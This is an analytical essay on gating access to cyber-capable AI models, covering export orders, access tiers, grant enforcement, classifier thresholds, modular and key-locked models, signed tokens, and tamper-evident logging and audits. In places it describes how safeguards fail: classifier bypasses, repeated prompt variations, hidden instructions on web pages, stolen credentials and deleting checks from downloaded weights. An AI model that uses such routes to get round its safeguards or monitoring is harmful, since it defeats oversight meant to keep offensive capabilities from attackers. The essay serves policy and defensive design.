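RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, criticises companies and the US government for providing neither shared criteria for access nor a way to contest decisions. It contrasts the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The Act is a good example of how officials should examine an AI system, but it doesn't set criteria for deciding which penetration testers to approve.

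RUSI is also concerned about America's allies, who learned in June that they could lose access to a leading model overnight. Some may respond by building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, which would leave the US government with less control over who uses these capabilities than it had before.

### The case for acting fast

Commerce's defenders can reasonably say that a 90-day review is too slow for an emergency. If attackers could use Fable 5 to write exploits, every day of consultation would have given them another day with the model. They might also have learned from a public comment period that a bypass existed. Mayer Brown makes a version of this argument, noting that the government saw a serious threat, used the tools it had, and could still write more precise rules later.

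Acting quickly is also easier to justify for a hosted model than for most exports. Once a reaction vessel has left port, a refusal may be useless. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening and back on when the government was satisfied, so the damage from a mistaken order lasted days or weeks. Some of that damage fell on defenders, who lost the model along with everyone else, while attackers could turn to other companies' models.

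This is a good argument for a short suspension, but it doesn't justify 18 days without an outside review. American wiretap law allows certain officials to start listening in an emergency before a judge approves. They must then apply for an order within 48 hours, and if the judge refuses, they have to stop and the law treats what they recorded as illegally obtained. Commerce could likewise have suspended access on the Friday evening and shown its evidence confidentially to an independent reviewer by Sunday. The reviewer could also have asked whether the order needed to cover every foreigner, and whether known defenders could keep their access from the start, an exception Commerce took two weeks to make.

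Mayer Brown points to another option, a holding category on the control list for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. BIS could publish a definition of the worrying capabilities there, so that every developer would know when it needed a licence instead of finding out by letter. Writing the definition would take time, so this would work better for future models than for those already in use.

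Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has just lost its best product, so it has a strong interest in more procedure. Still, the demand is modest, since exporters of reaction vessels already get most of what it asks for.

### GPT-5.6 without a letter

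OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 the day Commerce issued Annex A, but without an export-control letter. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI said it shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI expected the customer list to grow the following week.

OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought this was the best way to reach more customers within weeks. Its own tests gave some support to its objection that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". In tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't produce a working one, and OpenAI concluded that the model was below the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Because OpenAI was judging its own product, the government had good reason to want a second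 opinion, but getting one doesn't require officials to review a list of customers.

Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the government's improvised use of its existing powers a "backdoor licensing regime". Kessler's July testimony to Congress supports this description. He said companies now know that BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the president's executive order.

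The informal route can be worse than the formal one for a customer left off the list. Legion could argue in court that Commerce had no power to issue its written order. A security firm that didn't get GPT-5.6 in June had no order to challenge, and it might not have known whether the refusal came from OpenAI or the White House.

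## How a model service enforces a grant

A grant has no effect until the software that runs the model treats the grant holder differently from other users. The software also limits how precise a grant can be. In June, Anthropic's service couldn't distinguish foreigners from Americans, so everyone lost access to both models under the export order. Similarly, a grant that allows tests of only one gateway can't be enforced that narrowly if the service can't identify which machine a request concerns.

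### The procedure

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the full sequence of checks behind its programme, but a service that enforces warrant-style grants would have to do roughly the following:

1. Authenticate the user. The service checks the login or key that came with the request and works out which person and organisation it belongs to.
2. Find a live grant. The service looks in its own records for a grant that names this user and this model, and checks that the grant has started, hasn't ended and is still in force. If there is none, the ordinary safeguards apply.
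3. Classify the request. A classifier sorts it into a category, such as exploit development. If the grant lists targets, the service also has to identify the target.
4. Compare the category and the target with the scope.
5. Answer or refuse. For a request within the scope, the service lifts the relevant block and passes the request to the model. It may also check the answer before the user sees it, since a model can produce more than the user asked for.
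6. Record the decision and the grant behind it.

Suppose it is 13 January, the third day of Alder Security's grant to test the water utility. Lindqvist asks for an exploit for a flaw in the staff remote-access gateway, which is on the target list. The exploit works, and Lindqvist finds that the gateway leads to a supplier's server, which isn't on the list. Lindqvist asks for an exploit for that server too.

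| Step | Exploit for the gateway, 203.0.113.20 | Exploit for the supplier's server, 198.51.100.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate | Lindqvist, of Alder Security | Lindqvist, of Alder Security |
| Find a live grant | The Northmere Water grant, which runs until 25 January | The same grant |
| Classify | Exploit development, against the gateway | Exploit development, against an unknown server |
| Compare | Task and target are both in the scope | The task is in the scope but the target isn't |
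| Answer or refuse | The model writes the exploit | The service refuses, names the unlisted target and explains how to apply for an amendment |
| Record | Allowed under the Northmere grant | Refused, with the reason |

The two requests belong to the same category and differ only in their target. A service that checked only the category would allow both. The programmes of 2026 probably would too, because their permissions don't list targets.

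Even a service with a target list may not be able to tell which target a request involves. Lindqvist could paste in code from the supplier's server without mentioning the address. It is easier to control the target on the network, for example with a firewall that lets the testers' agent reach only the listed addresses. OpenAI recommends several such controls to Daybreak customers, including isolated environments, profiles that limit what an agent may touch, and an "auto-review" mode that evaluates risky actions before the agent carries them out. But the customer sets these up, so they are much better at stopping a wayward agent than at stopping a dishonest customer.

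The second step must rely on the service's own records, never on the conversation, because anyone can type that they have permission. The research system in *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) unlocks only if a trusted server supplies the logical value "true". If the value is missing, misspelt, or supplied as the text "true", the system treats the user as unauthorised. Engineers call this failing closed, and it means a software fault delays an honest user instead of giving a stranger an exploit.

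### Adjusting the classifiers for an account

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort requests about cybersecurity.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, hiding from antivirus software | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, security tests of industrial controls | Blocked until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to "known good actors" |
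| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Often allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks much of the low-risk work because of what it calls a safety margin. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the company chooses the score at which blocking starts. As an invented example, suppose scores run from 0 to 100, most requests for exploits score about 80, and most questions about scanning a public website score about 35. Blocking everything above 60 would stop most requests for exploits and allow most questions about scanning, but it would miss some blandly worded requests for exploits that score only 45. Blocking everything above 30 would catch those too, along with most of the harmless questions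 about scanning. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models, accepting more wrongly blocked users in return for fewer missed attacks.

For an approved customer, a company could raise the score at which the service blocks a request or have the service ignore a category. Anthropic says only that it adjusts the safeguards to the customer's tier. The tiers don't match the four categories neatly. Red Team Access covers most of the high-risk category, but security tests of power grids need Specialized Access. Red Team Access also covers imitating known attackers and building offensive tools. This work often involves hiding from antivirus software, which the July list prohibits. Either Anthropic relaxed part of the prohibited category for these customers, or the classifiers still block much of what the tier is supposed to allow.

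An administrator assigns the access to a workspace or a role. Lindqvist's workspace for the water utility would have reduced safeguards, while all other workspaces would keep the ordinary ones. The default workspace can't have the access. On the smaller Team plans, the access applies to every user, including accounting staff. It never extends beyond cybersecurity, so a penetration tester who asks about biological viruses is blocked like anyone else.

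The adjustment stays on for everything that happens in the workspace. If a tester's agent reads a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions, it does so with reduced safeguards, even if the tester only wanted a summary.

### OpenAI's switch for each request

OpenAI's controls make the user ask for the unlock each time. After OpenAI approves an organisation, one of the organisation's owners turns on the approved tier for a named project, which has its own keys and settings. The manager of a single project can't do this, so the programmers who would use the unlock can't give it to themselves. The change takes up to about 15 minutes to take effect.

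The software that calls the model then has to include a field named access_programs.cyber in its request. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the value is daybreak_blue or daybreak_red, depending on the model. The onboarding guide adds a third value, standard, which keeps the ordinary safeguards. Those safeguards also apply if a request to GPT-6.1 Terra leaves the field out. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the equivalent is a switch that is off by default.

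The field takes effect only if the key belongs to an enabled project and the organisation has approval for the model. The request has to name the model separately, so choosing daybreak_red doesn't move the user to a more permissive one.

This is sensible because testers spend much of their day on work that needs no special access, such as writing reports. It could also help a reviewer see which requests the user meant to make under the permission. But the field identifies only a tier. If it included the number of a particular grant, the service could look up Northmere Water's targets and dates, and Alder Security couldn't accidentally use the same permission for another client.

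Users have some trouble finding out why a request failed. OpenAI distinguishes refusals by the model itself from blocks by the surrounding system, which may stop a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. Its onboarding guide suggests that users test their access by asking for a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a toolkit for building web pages, and running it only on their own machines. If the model declines and offers a defensive tool instead, the cause could be the wrong key, the wrong model or a policy limit, and OpenAI tells customers to check each possibility. They would not have to do this if the refusal gave its reason, like the one Lindqvist received.

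### Models trained to refuse less

Neither kind of adjustment helps much when the model refuses requests. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of advanced requests even through Daybreak Blue, while the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained that it kept refusing their requests.

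OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level. In one published example, the user asks for a program that bypasses the permission prompts of a Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so the program would be as useful to a thief as to a tester. Sol refused both with and without the surrounding safeguards. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

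The completion rate measures how often a model responds to such requests. The rate is good evidence that the training removed refusals, but it doesn't show whether the model refuses the people it should, because a model that helped every extortionist who asked would score 100%.

It doesn't measure skill either. On ExploitBench, where an agent has to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. So Sol is capable of a lot of advanced offensive work that it often declines. OpenAI doesn't explain the contrast, but a benchmark's set-up may look more like authorised work than a bare request for a program that steals cookies.

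A permissive model makes enforcement simple because the service mainly has to control which accounts can call it. But every grant holder gets the same model, whether the job involves a water utility's gateway or a bank's website, and the developer has to restrict it again with instructions and classifiers. OpenAI keeps some safeguards even for Daybreak Red.

### Modules that the service can leave out

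Wybitul proposed using gradient routing to put each restricted subject into a separate part of the model. As a model trains, each batch of text produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters. Gradient routing applies the adjustments from chosen texts only to chosen parameters, so what the model learns about virology, for instance, ends up mostly in a virology module.

In this design, the developer first makes a model forget the restricted subjects. It then trains a new model to imitate the first, and routes the gradients from virology texts into the new model's virology module. When a user asks which features of a virus antibodies recognise, the model activates the module. A monitor outside the model detects the activation and blocks the answer if the user is not authorised. An attacker could try to avoid the monitor by keeping the module inactive, but would then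 lose the knowledge stored there. The design was entirely theoretical in 2025.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built and tested a model with a core that is always active and a small module for each restricted subject. During training, virology text passes through both the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Updating the core more often would help the model learn the subject, but more of the knowledge would remain when the service left the module out. General text trains the core, occasionally with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

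The main experiment used a fairly small model, with 800 million parameters. It was trained on 16 billion tokens (fragments of words) of general text and 160 million tokens about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The researchers compared it with the most reliable alternative, training a separate model for each set of permissions without the forbidden texts. That takes five times as much computing for five sets. The single modular model nearly matched the five separate ones, both in what it kept and in what it lost.

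Another test measured whether further training on about half a million tokens of forbidden text could restore the missing knowledge. This training mostly reversed a standard "unlearning" method, which is meant to suppress knowledge after a model has been trained. The modular model resisted about as well as models that had never seen the forbidden texts, although an attacker with much more text could probably recover some of the knowledge.

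Roland and colleagues measured how much a model had lost with a compute ratio, s/S. S is the full length of an ordinary model's training, and s is the point in that training at which the ordinary model predicts the forbidden text as well as the restricted model does. In one experiment they labelled only half the training text by subject, a realistic condition because labelling every web page that mentions hacking is impractical. With its modules left out, the modular model had a ratio of 0.60 on the forbidden subjects. Ordinary filtering gave a ratio of 0.85 because it didn't remove the unlabelled texts. Even a ratio of 0.60 can still leave a model with much of the ability, since most learning happens early in training. The loss was larger in bigger models, up to 5 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

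The service can switch on any combination of the four modules, so one training run provides 16 (2⁴) sets of permissions. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could write an exploit. They also don't know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Knowledge of attack and defence overlaps, so a module can separate cybersecurity from cooking much more easily than attack from defence. This method is therefore better suited to controlling access to virology than to separating Daybreak Blue from Daybreak Red.

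Huang and Singh tested whether a module that is supposed to be off stays off. They worked with two "mixture of experts" models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They added 32 private experts to one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The router normally picks the experts with the highest scores, but the system first adds −∞ to the score of each expert the user is not authorised to use, so nothing in the prompt can make the router select it. The researchers tried 64 scenarios, including fake administrator messages, missing permissions, and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. The system denied access 96 times, and no private expert ran in any of those cases.

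For comparison, an ordinary software switch controlled access to an adapter, a set of extra parameters added to an existing model. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times on requests that the switch should have blocked, compared with nearly 2.9 million times when access was allowed. The leak was tiny, but it is a good reason to inspect what the system runs as well as its answers.

The private experts contained ordinary, harmless skills at using software tools. They raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0% on one benchmark and left it about the same on another (15.0% without them, 14.4% with them). The public part of a model may also have already learned much of the same skill, and this method doesn't remove it. Roland and colleagues' method does remove knowledge, so a developer would want to combine the two.

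Both experiments leave out the monitor in Wybitul's design. The permission determines which modules are available before the model reads the request, so the service doesn't need to recognise a virology question to withhold the virology module.

### Models that respond to a secret key

Other researchers have tried to make the model itself respond to a key. The simplest key is a password in the prompt. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) trains a model on two versions of each example. The model learns to answer when the right key precedes the question and to produce a short marker meaning "blocked" when there is no key. The roles in the experiment were general use, code and mathematics. Either the user or the service can add the key, but the service is the better choice because users paste prompts into e-mails and public forums, which would expose any key they had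 typed.

A key can also change the model's parameters. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the owner makes the model useless by altering a few parameters on which it depends heavily. The key is a short list of those parameters' positions and correct values, which is used to restore them. *SpanKey* (2026) instead feeds a secret signal into the middle layers of the network, and users without it get degraded answers. Both methods are better suited to protecting a whole model from theft than to releasing one dangerous skill, because they also degrade the model for ordinary tasks, such as writing a cover letter, that users without a key should still be able to get help with.

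*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) comes closer to what a grant requires. Its model works normally without a key. An authorised user can use the key to rearrange a small subset of the parameters and get a second configuration with the restricted capabilities. The developer trains both configurations together on public data, then trains only the keyed one on the restricted material. Since anyone can download the model, access to those capabilities has to be controlled by the key instead of a server.

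None of these keys is a grant, because a key doesn't record who is using it, for what purpose or against which target, and it still works after the job has ended. On a hosted service, the procedure's second step can add those limits, and the key then serves mainly as extra protection in case somebody steals the model file.

### Signed tokens

A signed token can itself carry the terms of the grant. The token is a short digital document that names Alder Security, the three testers, the model, the targets and the end date, and the issuer signs it with a secret key. The model service checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. If Lindqvist added the supplier's server to the list of targets, the signature would no longer match and the service would reject the token. The service would also reject the unaltered token after the end date, 25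 January.

Websites have used signed, expiring tokens for years, but using them to let an outside body approve access to an AI model is untested. If the independent panel held the signing key, the vendor's service could refuse any request that arrived without the panel's signature. Two-key approval would require two signatures. An employee in sales couldn't approve a favourite customer alone. The vendor could still remove the check because it runs the service, so someone would have to inspect the service. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to accept grants signed by an outside issuer.

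*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) tries to extend tokens to models that people run on their own computers. For each request x, the user's software computes a fingerprint h(x) and sends it to the model's owner. If the owner approves, it returns a token p = σ(h(x), k), where k is the owner's secret key and σ is the signing method. The downloaded model should work properly only when it receives both the request and the matching token, so a token for one request won't work for another. The owner sees only the fingerprint, which keeps the request private and would suit a hospital with patient records. But an issuer of cyber grants can't judge from a fingerprint whether the request is within the grant's scope.

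The harder problem is making the model depend on the token. If the software only checks the signature before running the model, an attacker can find and delete the check. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible in theory with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can usefully take it apart. The method isn't practical for large models.

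They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, an attacker can train a good copy of the model from about C(d + log(1/δ))/ε² answers, where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many answers. An issuer could make copying harder by limiting the number of answers per grant.

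The version Cheng and colleagues built is more modest. Hidden fingerprints trained into the model let the owner detect unauthorised use afterwards and impose a financial penalty. This "next-day security", as they call it, may be enough to collect unpaid licence fees, but it acts too late to prevent harm such as a hospital losing its files overnight.

### How the methods fail

| Method | Wrong classification | Stolen credential | Bypassed safeguards | Downloaded weights |
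|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted classifiers, with or without a switch for each request | Holders meet needless blocks, or out-of-scope requests get through | The thief gets the holder's access and can set the switch too | Outsiders get help meant for holders | The classifiers stay behind on the server |
| Permissive model | Matters less, because access depends mainly on the account | The thief gets everything the model will do | Outsiders must still get past the ordinary model's refusals | Anyone with a copy has an unlocked model |
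| Removable modules | Mislabelled training text can leave knowledge in the core | The thief gets the holder's modules | Little to bypass if the knowledge is really absent | Safe only if the developer removes the modules first |
| Secret key in the model | The key opens everything behind it, whatever the request | The key works for anyone | An attacker may find another way to restore the capability | The key is the only barrier left |
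| Signed token | The service still has to classify each request | The thief can use it until it expires, unless it is tied to a device | No extra protection | An attacker can delete a simple check |

Some classifications will inevitably be wrong. A classifier has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul cites a rate of around 0.5% for legitimate requests wrongly refused by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier system for blocking dangerous requests. He estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. His proposal also allows the service to answer when the classification is uncertain, but log the exchange in more detail. That is much easier to justify for Lindqvist, whom the issuer can telephone, than for an anonymous user.

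Someone with a stolen credential can pass the first two steps of the procedure, and the later steps then treat the thief as the authorized user. Shorter-lived credentials help, and Anthropic requires customers to turn off API keys in workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access, a rule that will extend to Defense Access from 15 December. A narrow scope limits the damage when these precautions fail. If the service enforced the target list, somebody who stole Lindqvist's login could attack only the utility's listed systems for a few days, whereas a standing permission for penetration testing would let the thief attack anyone.

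Enforcement can also fail when an attacker bypasses the safeguards without a grant. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, American and British government testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's classifiers, both before and after release. If attackers could easily bypass the public safeguards, the application process would mostly burden honest people.

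Some bypasses are less serious. In July Anthropic proposed scoring them from 0 to 4 based on how much the bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is a bypass that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been serious in December 2021, but it would score 0 now because every scanner detects the flaw. Issuers could likewise stop requiring a grant once public tools can do the same work.

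Downloaded weights are the hardest case because users run the model themselves, with no service to enforce the grant. The most dependable protection is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the release, which Roland and colleagues suggest developers could do by removing the restricted modules from the public copy. A legitimate tester would then have nothing to unlock and would have to use a hosted service instead. A keyed model keeps the capability available to approved users, but if one of them posts the key or the unlocked parameters online, anyone can use the capability and the issuer can't take it back.

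## Logging and auditing use under a grant

The software that enforces a grant will sometimes let through a request it should have blocked, so someone has to check afterwards what the holder did. Search warrants have a procedure for this. Under Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, officers write an inventory of what they took and leave copies of the inventory and the warrant for the person they searched. They then send both documents back to the court, a step lawyers call making a return.

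Wiretaps have stricter rules because the people overheard don't know they are being recorded. When a wiretap order expires, the police give the recordings to the judge, who seals them, and the government must keep them for ten years. Within 90 days, the judge normally has a notice sent to the people named in the order, although the judge can postpone it. Judges and prosecutors also report every wiretap to the federal courts' administrative office, which publishes the annual Wiretap Report. The report lists the number of orders, the suspected crimes, the costs, how many people the police overheard, how many conversations were incriminating, and how many arrests and convictions followed.

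All of these have a counterpart in an AI grant.

| After a warrant or wiretap | After an AI grant |
|---|---|
| Return and inventory | A report to the issuer on the exploits the holder wrote, the targets it tried them on and anything it did outside the scope |
| Notice to the person affected | A message to the owner of every system the holder touched |
| Sealed recordings | The full log, in safe custody |
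| Wiretap Report | An annual public count of grants and what came of them |

Northmere Water, the utility in the earlier example, already knows that Alder Security is testing its systems. Notifying owners matters more when they never agreed to the testing, as with the supplier whose server Lindqvist found behind the gateway. If an agent probes that server overnight, the supplier will see what looks like an attack, and someone should tell it who was responsible and what they reached. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme guide seems to require this.

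### What to record

A useful log has an entry for every request, including the refused ones. The entry for Lindqvist's request about the supplier's server might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grant | Northmere Water, 11 to 25 January 2027 |
| User and time | M. Lindqvist, 13 January, 2.12 p.m. |
| Model | The version named in the grant |
| Request category | Exploit development |
| Target | 198.51.100.7, not on the list |
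| Tool actions | None |
| Decision | Refused, because the target is outside the scope |

The grant comes first because a reviewer can't tell whether a request was allowed without knowing which grant it belongs to. Tool actions, the commands an agent runs to do things like scan an address or log in to a server, are the hardest part to record fully. The vendor sees the commands the model asks for, but if a tester copies an exploit into a file and runs it by hand, the vendor's log shows only that the model wrote it. The holder therefore needs its own record of network traffic. OpenAI recommends that customers monitor what their agents do, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, but a recommendation alone doesn't give the issuer any records to inspect.

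Different readers need different parts of the log. Alder Security should be able to read all its own entries, if only to catch a tester misusing the account. The vendor needs the text of suspicious requests, and the issuer usually needs only the fields in the table. An outside auditor should be able to ask for the full text of any entry, under a duty of confidentiality. Northmere also has a good claim to see the entries about its own systems.

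### Detecting changes to the log

A tester who broke the rules, or an employee covering for one, might want to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, called a hash. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on everything in the log.

You can work out a toy version by hand. Each entry is the last number of the target's address, so the gateway at 203.0.113.20 becomes 20 and the supplier's server at 198.51.100.7 becomes 7. We get each hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts at 11. Suppose someone later changes the 7 to a 20 to make it look as if Lindqvist had asked only about the gateway.

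| Request | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for the gateway | 7 × 11 + 20 = 97, so the hash is 97 | 97 |
| Exploit for the supplier's server | 7 × 97 + 7 = 686, so the hash is 86 | 7 × 97 + 20 = 699, so the hash is 99 |
| Second exploit for the gateway | 7 × 86 + 20 = 622, so the hash is 22 | 7 × 99 + 20 = 713, so the hash is 13 |

Anyone who wrote down the final hash, 22, can repeat the calculation, get 13 and know that the log has changed. Someone could easily cheat this toy rule by changing two entries so that their effects cancel, but nobody knows how to do that with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

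Somebody who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The vendor should therefore send its latest hash to the issuer regularly, perhaps every hour, so that the issuer can check the log later without storing any exploits. The chain can also use a hash of each prompt instead of the prompt itself, which lets the vendor delete old prompts without breaking the chain. But a hash chain can't reveal requests that were never logged.

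Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a log, which staff can't alter, of each time a reviewer opens a customer's retained conversations. Nobody at the company can read these conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. This protects customers from nosy employees, and an issuer should want the same protection for the record of what holders do.

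### What Anthropic keeps

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps data longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it.

The company's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker can send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each may look like an odd but harmless question, while the series is obviously an attack.

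If the service deleted every log entry after 30 days, an auditor who came once a year would find almost none left. Entries from the first day of Alder Security's grant would be deleted on 10 February, 16 days after the grant ends.

The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention, except that an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero data retention for its own internal security work. An earlier Anthropic application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible.

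The exemption gives eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, becomes generally available. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers will be able to keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will examine a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks and signs of stolen credentials. It will send any warnings directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn, but its programme guide still describes general availability as forthcoming.

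Anthropic argues that checking each request separately and then discarding it is "not sufficient" to catch sophisticated misuse. By that reasoning, Anthropic can't properly monitor the exempt organisations, some of which may have permission to write exploits. These organisations may well be trustworthy, since Anthropic designed the new system with large banks and similar companies, but anyone who stole a login from one of them would benefit from the exemption too.

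Companies can use Claude on Amazon's cloud through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers to agree to share their data with the model's provider before they can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. But Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the Cyber Verification Program requires by default. The programme is therefore open on Bedrock only to organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention.

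### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Business customers can apply for zero data retention, which OpenAI approves separately from Daybreak.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, a different way to look for patterns in the requests of customers who don't want OpenAI to keep their data. Automated systems examine related requests together, while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses OpenAI's storage and the customer's encryption keys. The customer receives any alert in full, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity. If OpenAI restricts the account, the customer can appeal by sharing the text. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most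 capable cyber model, with zero data retention must have Private Safety Processing set up, so there is always some monitoring across requests.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for specific models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep the requests that its classifiers flag and have people read them. It must notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest customers but also lets anyone misusing the model stop before retention begins.

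When Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies in August, they seemed to be moving in opposite directions. Anthropic's new system has since brought them closer, and the remaining difference is who receives the warning. Anthropic's design warns the customer. This works well for a bank whose employee has lost a password, because the bank wants to know, but badly if the grant holder is responsible for the misuse. At a firm with three testers, the person who reads the warning might be the one who caused it. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI would at least learn that something had happened.

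OpenAI wouldn't learn much, though, because an alert for "exploit development, high severity" could refer to Alder Security's permitted work on the gateway or to an attack on a hospital. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that under OpenAI's approach the vendor holds the alert, while zero data retention moves the burden of investigating it to the customer.

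Small customers leave the fullest records of their use. OpenAI's consumer plans never had zero data retention, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out, and Anthropic already kept data from its consumer plans. So a freelancer with permission for defensive work leaves a record with the vendor, while a large company with permission to write exploits may not.

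### Secrets in the log

Companies have good reasons to ask for zero data retention. By the end of its test, Alder Security's log might contain a working exploit for Northmere's gateway, a map of its network and a way into pump controllers that other utilities probably use too. Anyone who stole the log would get the results of two weeks' skilled work, perhaps months before the flaws were fixed.

A vendor's log is even more dangerous because it combines the work of many firms. A complete record of the Linux kernel research with GPT-6 Cyber, for example, would have contained hundreds of working exploits. Anthropic promises to notify customers of a breach as its contracts require, so it would notify Alder Security. Northmere would depend on Alder to pass on the notice, and the other utilities might never hear about the breach.

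The NSA would find a log full of unfixed flaws very useful, which is another reason to keep it out of the issuer's role.

Leaving the logs with the customer removes the single large target. The vendor still has some access, because its software has to read the text to review it. Tetali, who works on this at OpenAI, suggests in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technical guarantees could make this easier to trust. One is remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify which program a computer is running. A bank could use it to check that the review software is the version it approved. Tetali also lists unresolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

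Customer storage creates a worse problem for audits because the holder can delete the evidence. If the issuer has the hashes from the hash chain, it can detect any altered or removed entry, and the grant could treat a missing entry as a breach of its terms. The issuer would have proof of what the log contained while Alder Security kept the exploits.

Software can check every request without showing anyone a client's secrets. But it needs the terms of the grant, because a request for an exploit for 203.0.113.20 is fine if it comes from Lindqvist but alarming from almost anyone else. Neither company's permissions specify targets, so their software can look for signs of serious misuse but can't check whether a tester stayed on the permitted systems.

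Sampling exposes fewer secrets because a person reads only some of the requests, but it can miss requests outside the grant's scope. Suppose Alder Security makes 2,000 requests, ten of them outside the scope, and an auditor reads a random 10%. The chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If only one request was outside the scope, the chance is 10%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, the auditor would have to read about 26% of the log.

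Random sampling can estimate how often holders break the rules, but it is likely to miss a holder who did so only once. A better plan is to read everything the service refused or flagged, plus a small random sample of the rest to see what the software missed.

### Auditing the holder, the issuer and the programme

An audit of the holder checks whether Alder Security stayed within its scope. The auditor needs the grant, the log and ideally evidence that Alder didn't produce. Northmere could provide this, because its systems record who connected to them. If they show an attack from Alder's address on a day when Alder's log is empty, the discrepancy needs explaining. Neither company appears to publish the results of such audits. The nearest thing is Anthropic's misuse report, which isn't an audit of approved holders.

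An audit of the issuer checks whether it made good decisions. The auditor could sample past applications at random, including refused ones, remove the outcomes and have a second reviewer decide them again. If the two reviewers often disagree, the result depends too much on who reviews the application. This wouldn't catch a forgery that fools both reviewers, so the auditor should also submit fake applications.

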